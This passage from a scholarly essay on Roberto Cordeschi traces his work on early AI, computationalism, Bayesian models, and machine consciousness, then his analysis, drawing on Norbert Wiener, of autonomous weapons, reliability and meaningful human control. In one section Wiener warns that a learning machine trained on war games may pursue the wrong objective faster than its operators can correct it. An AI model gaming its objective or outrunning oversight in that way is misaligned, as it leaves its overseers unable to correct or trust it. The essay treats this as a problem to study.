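Otto Schmitt, a biologist, complained at the same meeting that computers reasoned in black and white. He argued that people cope with sketchy and conflicting information, and that machines would need a "grey logic" to do the same. His example was a driver who has to decide in an instant whether to break the speed limit. Schmitt doubted that anyone could put the knowledge of what "democracy" is into a computer. Oettinger answered that programmers could in principle build in all existing explicit knowledge "in one swoop". Cordeschi reads this exchange as a prelude to the later problem of giving computers common sense, but he declines to call Schmitt a forerunner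 of fuzzy logic, since nothing in the transcript supports that.

Schmitt also underestimated what programs could do. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw were working on Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in formal logic. Trying every possible sequence of steps would take far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success. To prove a statement B, for example, it could look for a known theorem of the form "if A then B" and try to prove A instead. The result of each attempt guided the next. The three finished simulating the program by hand in December 1955, and a computer printed its first proof in August 1956.

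Simon's interest in heuristics came partly from the study of management. Operations research, the mathematical study of decisions that had developed around the Second World War, was meant to find the best choice and worked well on clearly defined problems. Simon thought real administrators have partial information and limited ability to calculate, so they settle for a choice that is good enough. At the 1956 symposium, David Sayre of IBM described similar difficulties in scheduling production and controlling air traffic. John Mauchly, one of the builders of the early computer ENIAC, used the term "artificial intelligence" in his reply, perhaps its first public use before Dartmouth.

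Cordeschi shows that these arguments were circulating at the time, and he links some of them to the Dartmouth meeting. Shannon and Rochester signed the proposal for it, and Newell and Simon brought Logic Theorist to it. The evidence for Schmitt's influence is weaker, because his complaints resemble later ones but Cordeschi does not trace anyone's later work to them.

### MacKay, Newell and Simon

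In 1955 the logician Walter Pitts divided the people simulating intelligence into those who imitated the nervous system and those who imitated "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". He expected both groups to reach the same result. Cordeschi remarks that they diverged instead. In *Steps toward the synthetic method* he compared a theory from cybernetics with one from early AI.

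The British cyberneticist Donald MacKay worked on self-organizing systems, which change their own structure as a result of what happens to them. In papers of the 1950s he described a machine that pursues a goal by trying out responses, each with a certain probability. A response becomes more probable when it succeeds and less probable when it fails. Responses that work well together become routines, and a higher level of the machine selects among the routines in the same way. On this account, an agent solves a problem by reorganizing itself until its activity fits the situation, and nobody has to write the method in advance.

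Newell and Simon explained problem solving as a search guided by heuristics. Their General Problem Solver, the successor to Logic Theorist, compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operation, its new goal became making the operation applicable. They asked people to think aloud while solving the same problems and compared what these people said with the program's steps. The program itself was the theory, in an approach they called information-processing psychology.

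MacKay's account and Newell and Simon's are closer than the later dispute between symbolic and network approaches would suggest. In both, the agent acts on the difference between where it is and where it wants to be, as a thermostat does. They differ over what the theorist has to specify. MacKay wanted to explain how an agent acquires its methods, whereas Newell and Simon described the methods and left the neurons aside. Cordeschi (2002) notes in *New Steps Towards the Artificial* that Newell and Simon dismissed the cyberneticians' robots but recognised the modelling of nerve nets as a separate line of research. Simon placed both on one scale by how close they came to physiology.

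Cordeschi refused to present the comparison as a battle of paradigms. He agreed with Randall Beer, a researcher on dynamical models of behaviour, that such battles usually set "competing intuitions" against each other without producing testable predictions. This is sound advice, though it somewhat favours Newell and Simon, because their program ran and left a record that they could compare with a person's, while MacKay's machine was largely a design on paper.

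Newell, Shaw and Simon also hoped to end a division within psychology. Behaviourists asked for exact theories about observable behaviour, and Gestalt psychologists answered that such theories missed the complexity of thought. A program has to be exact for a machine to run it, but it can also be complex. *Steps toward the synthetic method* concludes, with Simon, that psychology practised this way is a "science of the artificial" and no longer a natural science as experimental psychologists had understood it.

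Cordeschi's reason is that such psychologists use the synthetic method. That is not quite enough, because meteorologists also run simulations, yet the weather is natural. Simon also had a reason based on the subject matter. He held that people's thinking adapts to their goals and surroundings, much as a designer adapts a tool to its use, and so could have been different. This premise makes the conclusion much stronger, but limits it to the parts of psychology that study such adaptable behaviour.

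### The defence of computationalism

Newell and Simon's programme depends on computationalism, the thesis that mental processes are computations. By the 1980s connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, were attacking this thesis, and advocates of dynamical systems and of embodied robots later joined them. Cordeschi and his former Salerno colleague Frixione replied in a chapter published in Italian in 2006 and in English in 2007. They asked whether the critics had refuted computationalism or only a cruder claim that people confuse with it.

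In *Computationalism Under Attack*, Cordeschi and Frixione divide the cruder claim, that the mind works like a desktop computer, into two parts. The first is that the mind carries out one step at a time and keeps its memory separate from its processor. The second is that the mind is a general-purpose machine, able in principle to run any program. The evidence is against both, since the brain has vast numbers of units working at once and at least some of its parts seem to be specialised. Someone can accept this evidence and remain a computationalist, because a computation can run in parallel and a device built for a single task still computes.

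The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a subtler attack, using James Watt's governor for steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again. The governor has no such cycle. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and equations describing how they change together explain its behaviour. Van Gelder proposed that cognition works more like the governor than like the computer.

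Cordeschi and Frixione point out that van Gelder himself accepts that a computer can calculate the behaviour of the dynamical systems that interest cognitive science. One could then suppose that such a system contains some uncomputable process that never shows in its behaviour, but there is no reason to believe in one. The other option is that van Gelder means by "computation" only the step-by-step kind, which is the cruder claim again.

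They then use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. The computational level specifies what outputs the system should produce from its inputs, and why. The algorithmic level specifies the procedure and the representations it uses. The implementation level specifies the physical parts, such as neurons. On this scheme, van Gelder's equations belong at the computational level because they describe what the system does. They don't explain how the system does it, but an algorithm could.

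This reply may count too many systems as computational. Equations also describe a planet's orbit, and few people think that the planet computes its path. Cordeschi and Frixione set aside the view that everything computes, and they can exclude planets because they define computationalism as a claim about processes that manipulate representations. But van Gelder can then say that the governor has no representations either, and that much of cognition may be like it. The dispute depends on whether dynamical explanations can do without representations, a question that Cordeschi and Frixione raise and leave open.

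They admit that standard theory defines computation for discrete symbols, and that mathematicians have no agreed definition for machines that work with continuous quantities. But they argue that showing the brain changes smoothly is not enough to require such machines, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, and a digital computer can handle fractions. It can therefore imitate a smooth change as finely as anyone likes. In *Objections to Computationalism*, Miłkowski surveys a broader range of popular objections and likewise finds that nearly all of them rest on uncharitable or incorrect readings.

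### Bayesian models and Marr's levels

Cordeschi had used Marr's levels to argue against van Gelder, but in the same period he was also arguing that researchers no longer kept the levels separate. In *Bayesian models and simulations in cognitive science* (2007), he and Giuseppe Boccignone, a computer scientist then at Salerno, ask what happens to Marr's scheme when cognitive scientists describe the mind as reasoning with probabilities.

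Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to revise a belief. One takes the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Boccignone and Cordeschi apply it to recognising an object O in an image I from an unknown viewpoint V:

P(O | I) ∝ P(O) × Σ_V P(I | O, V) × P(V)

Summing over all the possible viewpoints removes the unknown viewpoint from the answer. Suppose the object is equally likely to be a cup or a bowl, and equally likely to be seen from the side or from above. The image shows a round outline, which a cup produces with probability 0.1 from the side and 0.5 from above, and a bowl with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging over the viewpoints gives 0.3 for the cup and 0.5 for the bowl. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the bowl a probability of 62.5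 per cent.

For larger problems, researchers use a faster method. They draw the variables as a graph, with arrows for the dependencies, and run an algorithm called belief propagation, in which each point passes messages to its neighbours. The main example is Rajesh Rao's model of visual attention, in which the graph follows the anatomy of the brain. One variable stands for locations, which Rao assigns to the parietal cortex, and another for visual features, which he assigns to an area called V4. Both feed an intermediate variable, which leads to the image on the retina. Rao then matched the equation for belief propagation, term by term, with a standard equation for the voltage of a neuron. In the resulting model, a neuron's chance of firing represents the probability of a hypothesis.

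Marr wanted scientists to be able to state the task without mentioning the brain, but in Rao's model the statement of the task already includes the brain's layout. The algorithm is a general-purpose procedure that works on many different graphs. Boccignone and Cordeschi conclude that Marr's levels have become a hierarchy of models, each of which can be simulated. They add that much of the dispute between dynamical and computational explanations is therefore ill-posed, because the same process can be described by differential equations for neurons or, more coarsely, by probabilities.

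This convincingly describes how Rao worked, but it gives no reason to stop separating the levels. A person may behave as Bayes' rule recommends while using some simpler procedure. The difference matters more now because, according to Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025), cognitive scientists increasingly use a theory of how people should reason to describe how the mind works. *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (Xue and Rahnev, 2026) proposes testing the algorithm separately, by asking whether a model that explicitly applies Bayes' rule fits people's behaviour better than one that, for instance, compares the strength of the evidence with a threshold. To tell such models apart, Xue and Rahnev suggest having people judge the tilt of a striped patch under 64 conditions, which combine four prior probabilities, four reward schemes and four contrasts. Studies of how confident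 people feel about what they see have so far favoured models without Bayes' rule. These results are preliminary and concern one kind of judgement, but researchers could not state them clearly without Marr's distinction.

Five years later, Boccignone and Cordeschi applied the distinction to predictive coding, which the philosopher Andy Clark had proposed as the core of a unified theory of the mind. In predictive coding, higher layers of the brain send predictions down to lower layers, which send back only the errors. Boccignone and Cordeschi (2012) reply in *Predictive brains* that this is one possible algorithm for approximating Bayesian inference, and that Clark sometimes treats it as a model or a general strategy instead. They also doubt that the brain is arranged in the neat hierarchy the theory requires. They argue that foresight depends on emotion as well as cognition, and that these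 involve large networks in which one region serves many functions and one function uses many regions. Purely hierarchical models had fitted the timing of neural responses badly even in the visual areas.

Clark could answer that a theory may begin with a simple hierarchy and add connections later. Brette (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*. The original model that Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999 processes still images, so its "predictions" are guesses about an image that is already there. By contrast, someone who takes an umbrella because of dark clouds foresees getting wet unless they act, not a particular pattern of sensations at a particular moment. If Brette is right, Boccignone and Cordeschi conceded too much by discussing predictive coding as a contribution to explaining forethought, but their conclusion that it cannot unify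 the science of mind becomes stronger. Two more publications with Boccignone on levels of explanation, an article and an edited collection, appeared in 2015, after Cordeschi's death.

### Machine consciousness

Cordeschi wrote little about consciousness in machines. Cilia lists a short Italian piece of 2008, "Quale coscienza artificiale?", and two years later Cordeschi published a three-page comment in English with nearly the same title. In it he responded to the British philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, who had asked whether building a conscious machine is a sensible scientific goal.

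In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman thinks the concept of consciousness is too confused to study as a single question. A sleepwalker who opens a door and goes downstairs must have seen the handle and the steps. Most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious and that anyone asleep is unconscious, so the sleepwalker is both. Sloman recommends asking many smaller questions instead, about what different animals and machines can do, including in thought, and which designs would make it possible. Once scientists have explained all of that, he argues, there will be nothing left to explain.

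*Which kind of machine consciousness?* (2010) discusses two of Sloman's complaints and offers a couple of related examples. The first complaint is that researchers keep reinventing ideas that others discussed at length long ago. It suited Cordeschi, who had spent two decades showing that cognitive scientists had overlooked Hull and Craik. The second is that researchers argue over questions nobody can resolve, such as which animals have conscious experience. This recalls Cordeschi's agreement with Beer about battles of intuition.

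The standing objection to Sloman's programme comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose distinction between an "easy" and a "hard" problem Legg brings into the same debate in *Engineering Philosophy*. The easy problem is to find the mechanisms that carry out functions such as receiving sensory inputs. The hard problem is to explain why sensations accompany this processing and why they feel as they do. Chalmers holds that natural science cannot solve the hard problem even in principle. Sloman can reply that the hard problem uses the same confused concept, but he has to show that the confusion explains away the whole question, and the sleepwalker example shows only that the ordinary word has unclear boundaries. Cordeschi cannot avoid the objection by using the synthetic method either, because a builder can compare only behaviour, not feelings.

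## Wiener's warnings, robot weapons and the last years, 2004–2014

Ethics had played little part in the Italian debate that followed Somenzi's 1965 anthology on automata. Cordeschi took up the subject late and approached it as a historian. In June 2004 he and Tamburrini gave a paper on intelligent machines and warfare at a conference on computing and philosophy in Pavia, and in 2013 he published his own paper on robot weapons. Both papers draw on Norbert Wiener, who had worked on weapons during the Second World War and refused to do so afterwards.

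### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief that people can always step in and correct a machine because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. His main example was checkers. The simplest checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the record of past games between games and changes the weights to those that best match the games won. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, learning programs were beating the people who had written them.

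The programmer of such a machine knows every rule in it but may still not know why it chooses a particular move. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine. But if understanding it takes longer than the machine needs to act, people can criticize its actions only after the damage is done.

Wiener treated this as a problem of feedback. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about the position of his body. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an operator who has no information about when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt over unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

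Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough wars to train a machine. They would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points but lose everything else, including the nation. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make certain beforehand that its goal is the one they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

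Speed and purpose are separate problems here. A slower machine would give the operator time to stop it, but it would still be optimizing for the wrong score. A better scoring rule would correct that error, but the operator would still be unable to intervene in time if anything else went wrong.

### From light-seeking robots to learning weapons

Cordeschi and Tamburrini (2005), in *Intelligent machines and warfare*, place Wiener's objection in a longer history. Biologists regarded the first self-directing robots as models of how animals turn towards a stimulus, while engineers of the First World War saw a way to make "intelligent" torpedoes. The same people sometimes did both. The website *Electric Dog* reproduces passages from a 1916 book by Benjamin Miessner, who had built the light-seeking dog. Miessner explained that John Hammond's torpedo carried similar apparatus, so it would steer towards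 an enemy who turned a searchlight on it. He expected the dog to become a real "dog of war", free of fear and "without the human element so often susceptible to trickery".

Miessner was wrong about the trickery. Anyone who knew how the torpedo steered could have drawn it away with a lamp on an empty raft. It would head for the enemy only *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal, and one condition is that the brightest light belongs to an enemy ship. Cordeschi and Tamburrini reflected on such conditions in models of adaptive behaviour. These conditions matter much more in war than in biology, because an opponent looks for the unstated condition and breaks it, while an experimenter keeps the laboratory dark so that the lamp is the only light.

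The Second World War brought theorists and military engineers closer together. Wiener worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and in 1943 he, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow used a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. After the war he broke with this work. In January 1947 *The Atlantic* published his letter refusing to send a wartime paper to an engineer who was developing guided missiles. In his autobiography, quoted in a 2017 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Wiener wrote that he had come to see it as his duty to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity about the dangers of the new techniques.

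Cordeschi and Tamburrini were most interested in Wiener's reasons for dissenting. Besides the moral objection that weapons kill people, Wiener had an argument about what learning machines can be relied on to do, which even someone with no objection to weapons would have to answer. The 2005 paper strengthened that argument with an analysis of contemporary machine learning from examples.

### Why training gives no guarantee

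Tamburrini developed the point with Dante Marino a year later in *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini 2006), which describes how programmers usually train and test a learning system. A programmer gives the system labelled examples, such as pictures of tigers and of other things, and the system finds a rule that fits them. The programmer then tries the rule on a test set of examples the system has not seen. If the rule does about as well on these, the programmer takes this as evidence that it will do well on all other examples.

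Suppose a system labels 300 test pictures without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The programmer can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but only for pictures from the same source as the test pictures. If those all showed tigers by daylight, the calculation gives no information about tigers at night.

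A system can also overfit, meaning that it fits its examples too closely and picks up their accidental features. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment with an older learning method, on five tasks with noisy data, in which overfitting lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 per cent on most of the tasks. A good test result does not rule out overfitting, since the system may also overfit the test examples. The programmer has to assume that the examples are representative, and can justify this only by arguing from observed cases to unobserved ones, which raises the philosophical problem of induction.

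A mathematical theory called "probably approximately correct" learning does give guarantees. It identifies tasks for which a learner, given a reasonable number of random examples, will very probably find a rule that is very nearly right. Marino and Tamburrini point out that the theory assumes examples from a fixed source, usually without labelling errors, and that some simply stated tasks fall outside it. More seriously, the theory limits how often the learner errs but not how bad its errors are, so a robot that is right 999 times in 1,000 meets the standard even if its one error is catastrophic.

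A certificate that a learning machine performs well is valid only under certain conditions, which are unlikely to hold on a battlefield. This does not show that learning machines are worse than people, who also generalise from limited experience.

### The 2013 paper on robot weapons

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against "killer robots", in November 2012, and some academics were calling for a ban. Cordeschi's "Automatic decision-making and reliability in robotic systems" appeared the next year in *AI & Society*. He set the ethical issues aside because roboticists, philosophers and lawyers were already giving them growing attention. He wanted to show that the idea of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once switched on, leads to difficulties and even paradoxes, even apart from whether it is right to use one.

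Cordeschi used "autonomy" to mean the full automation of a robot's decision processes. This modest definition leaves out free will, consciousness and any goals the robot sets for itself. It makes autonomy a matter of engineering, so it is reasonable to ask whether an autonomous robot is reliable, just as it is for any other device.

The demands for autonomy and reliability conflict. A military force has most reason to automate a decision when events move too fast for a person or when it has lost contact with the robot. Designers are least able to describe and test these situations in advance. They can make the robot more reliable by restricting it to a few well-understood situations or by requiring a person's approval, but either step reduces its autonomy. Wiener had noticed the same conflict in slavery. The owner wants the slave to be intelligent enough to help and also completely obedient,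 but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

In a public talk in Verona in March 2014, which Univr Magazine reported, Cordeschi said that artificial agents are always imperfect at classifying their targets. He gave the example of a naval drone that has to tell fishing boats from aircraft carriers.

This is hard even for a good classifier. Suppose an area contains one carrier and 999 fishing boats, and the drone classifies each kind correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its designers can truthfully report that it is 99 per cent accurate. It will almost certainly recognise the carrier, but it will also mistake about ten fishing boats for carriers, so about nine in ten of its attacks would be mistakes.

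Asaro (2016), in *Roberto Cordeschi on cybernetics and autonomous weapons*, reads Cordeschi as extending Wiener's argument to the interaction between people and machines, and finding that interaction inherently unreliable as well. On this view, requiring an officer to approve each attack is not a reliable remedy. In this case, ten of the officer's eleven alarms are false, so he may learn to dismiss them and let the carrier through. If the engineers improve the drone until its alarms are nearly always right, he may learn to approve them without looking. Psychologists call this second habit automation bias, in which people follow a system's advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them.

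Human supervision does help in some conditions. An officer with a clear picture and a few minutes to decide would not confuse a fishing boat with an aircraft carrier. Supervision helps least in fog, over a jammed radio link, or during an attack that lasts seconds, which is also when commanders most want the machine to decide. It is close to a paradox that the military automates the decision because people are too slow or too error-prone, and then relies on a person to make the automation safe.

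### Precaution

One response is to forbid such weapons under the precautionary principle, which lets governments restrict a technology that may cause grave harm without waiting for proof. Strong versions of the principle forbid the technology until someone shows that it is safe. Cordeschi concluded that the paradoxes of automation and reliability are difficult to resolve by appealing to a strong version.

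His analysis of people and machines gives one reason. The strong principle works best when the alternative to the new technology is safe. If officers also misidentify ships, and do so in new ways when they work with computers, keeping a person in charge carries the same kind of risk. Applied consistently, the strong principle would forbid the supervised weapon too. In addition, no weapon can meet the demand for proof, because tests cover only the conditions in which they are run.

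A supporter of a ban could reply that a principle that forbids too much is less absurd for weapons than for medicines, because banning a weapon deprives nobody of a cure. They could also reply that the objection applies only to the strong version of the principle. Under a weaker version, a government could restrict autonomous weapons because the possible harm is grave and irreversible, without having to claim that the alternatives are safe.

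Wood (2024), in *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, criticises the reliability objection. International humanitarian law already requires states to test new weapons, and Wood argues that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a given task and user, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is reliable in general. A system might be reliable against incoming missiles on the open sea but useless at recognising fighters in a town. Judged this way, reliability seldom supports a blanket verdict on a weapon and is more useful for deciding when commanders may use it.

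This is a good answer to anyone who infers from unreliability alone that all autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but a weaker one to the problem Cordeschi and Tamburrini raised in 2005. A commander who has approved a weapon for one task has to know that the task hasn't changed by the time the weapon fires, and an enemy has a strong incentive to change it without the commander noticing.

### Asaro's reply

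Peter Asaro, an American philosopher who had himself called for a ban, answered Cordeschi in a long article in the journal *Paradigmi*. He agreed that the history of cybernetics helps to explain what autonomous weapons are, why people find them objectionable and how engineers might "tame" them. He disagreed with some of Wiener's and the early cyberneticians' assumptions about purpose and knowledge, and drew instead on second-order cybernetics, which studies systems that include their observer.

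The torpedo of 1943 shows the difference. For Wiener and his colleagues, it had a purpose because feedback guided it to a target, and an outside observer could see that purpose. A second-order cyberneticist adds that somebody decided what would count as a target. A sensor can measure heat, shape and speed, but people judge whether a man on a roof is a fighter or a repairman, and they often disagree about that judgement and have to answer for it. On this view, better engineering would not remove all of an autonomous weapon's errors, because some are not errors of measurement. The people who build, use and regulate weapons also belong to the system, so a ban can be useful by changing what they do. This last step is the most open to doubt, because a ban changes behaviour only as far as states comply with it.

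Asaro writes that Cordeschi found a ban on autonomous weapons unworkable, and this reading appears in both the Italian and the English summary of Asaro's article (*Paradigmi*, 2015). In his own summary of the 2013 paper, Cordeschi writes only that a strong precautionary principle hardly resolves the difficulties, and he does not mention a ban. Someone can reject the strong principle and still support a ban for another reason, such as human dignity or the laws of war. Cordeschi's co-author Tamburrini argued for a ban on moral and political grounds in *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome* (2018).

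States discuss autonomous weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and much of the discussion has been about human control, the remedy Cordeschi doubted. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) found overwhelming agreement in the debate that every weapon should remain under "meaningful human control". They traced some of the phrase's success to its ambiguity, and added that much remained to be settled about what makes control meaningful. The phrase also lets negotiators avoid distinguishing autonomy from automation, a distinction that Cordeschi's definition had already removed. In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement and to report to their 2026 review conference. In September 2025 the disarmament institute Archivio Disarmo completed *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive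 di regolazione* (Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2025), a report on military AI and the prospects for regulating it. The Italian foreign ministry supported the report, and Tamburrini contributed the first chapter.

### Verona and after

Cordeschi gave the Verona talk on 16 March 2014, at a public festival called Infinitamente, with Marco Gori, a computer scientist from Siena. The talk was about robots and "softbots", programs that act on their own in a network as robots do in a room. Cordeschi sorted them by degree of autonomy, from industrial robots, which follow their program and have few ways to move, to machines that decide for themselves what to do, cope with unexpected events and learn from experience. He named drones and softbots as examples of the latter, but most drones in 2014 had a pilot on the ground and were less autonomous than this suggests.

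Gori said that search engines' ranking programs determine what is relevant, and that users cannot always tell what the programs leave out. Cordeschi had written with the philosopher Teresa Numerico on search engines and on Wiener's idea of the information society. A search engine user resembles Wiener's patient with ataxia, because he is free to search again but lacks the information he needs to know that he should.

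Cordeschi then asked who is to blame when the naval drone makes a mistake. Marino and Tamburrini had already proposed an answer for learning robots in general, in reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had argued that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does because nobody controls it. They pointed out that the law often assigns responsibility without control. Parents pay for damage done by their children, and factory owners for harm to workers, even when no clear chain of causes leads back to them. Societies can decide in the same way who pays for a robot's mistakes.

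This works for a household robot that breaks a window. It is less satisfying for a drone that sinks a fishing boat, because the families will want to know whether anyone committed a crime, and compensation does not answer that question. Marino and Tamburrini partly allow for this, since they accept that the lack of control may leave a gap in moral responsibility and deny only that it leaves a gap in the law.

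Cordeschi died later in 2014. His last papers with Boccignone came out the following year, and Tamburrini and Nicole Dalia Cilia edited an issue of *Paradigmi* on "Machines, minds and adaptive behavior", which included Asaro's reply. Several other contributors continued lines of Cordeschi's work. Numerico argued that contact with cybernetics led Turing to see communication between people and machines as essential to machine intelligence. Giulia Rispoli described how Soviet cybernetics went from a rejected pseudoscience to an official instrument of communism, largely through the engineer Axel Berg.

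Two articles extended the discussion of artificial models. Frixione suggested that a kind of Turing test could connect scientific accounts of the mind with everyday talk about it. If researchers build a model from a scientific theory and people recognise what it does as, say, remembering or hesitating, the theory is still connected in some way to the ordinary concepts. Nicola Angius described a branch of cell biology in which researchers use an algorithm to check what a formal model of a simulation program implies, without writing the program itself, and then test the results on real cells.

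Cilia, Elena Gagliasso and Flavia Fabris organised the study day in Cordeschi's memory, held at Villa Mirafiori on 19 February 2016. According to the programme from Sapienza Università di Roma, it opened with a presentation of the *Paradigmi* issue, and the morning's speakers included Francesco Gagliardi, who later compared the synthetic method with the Ising model from physics. In the afternoon Numerico, Trautteur, Boccignone and others discussed automata and artificial intelligence, and the organisers reserved the last hour and a half for colleagues' recollections of Cordeschi.
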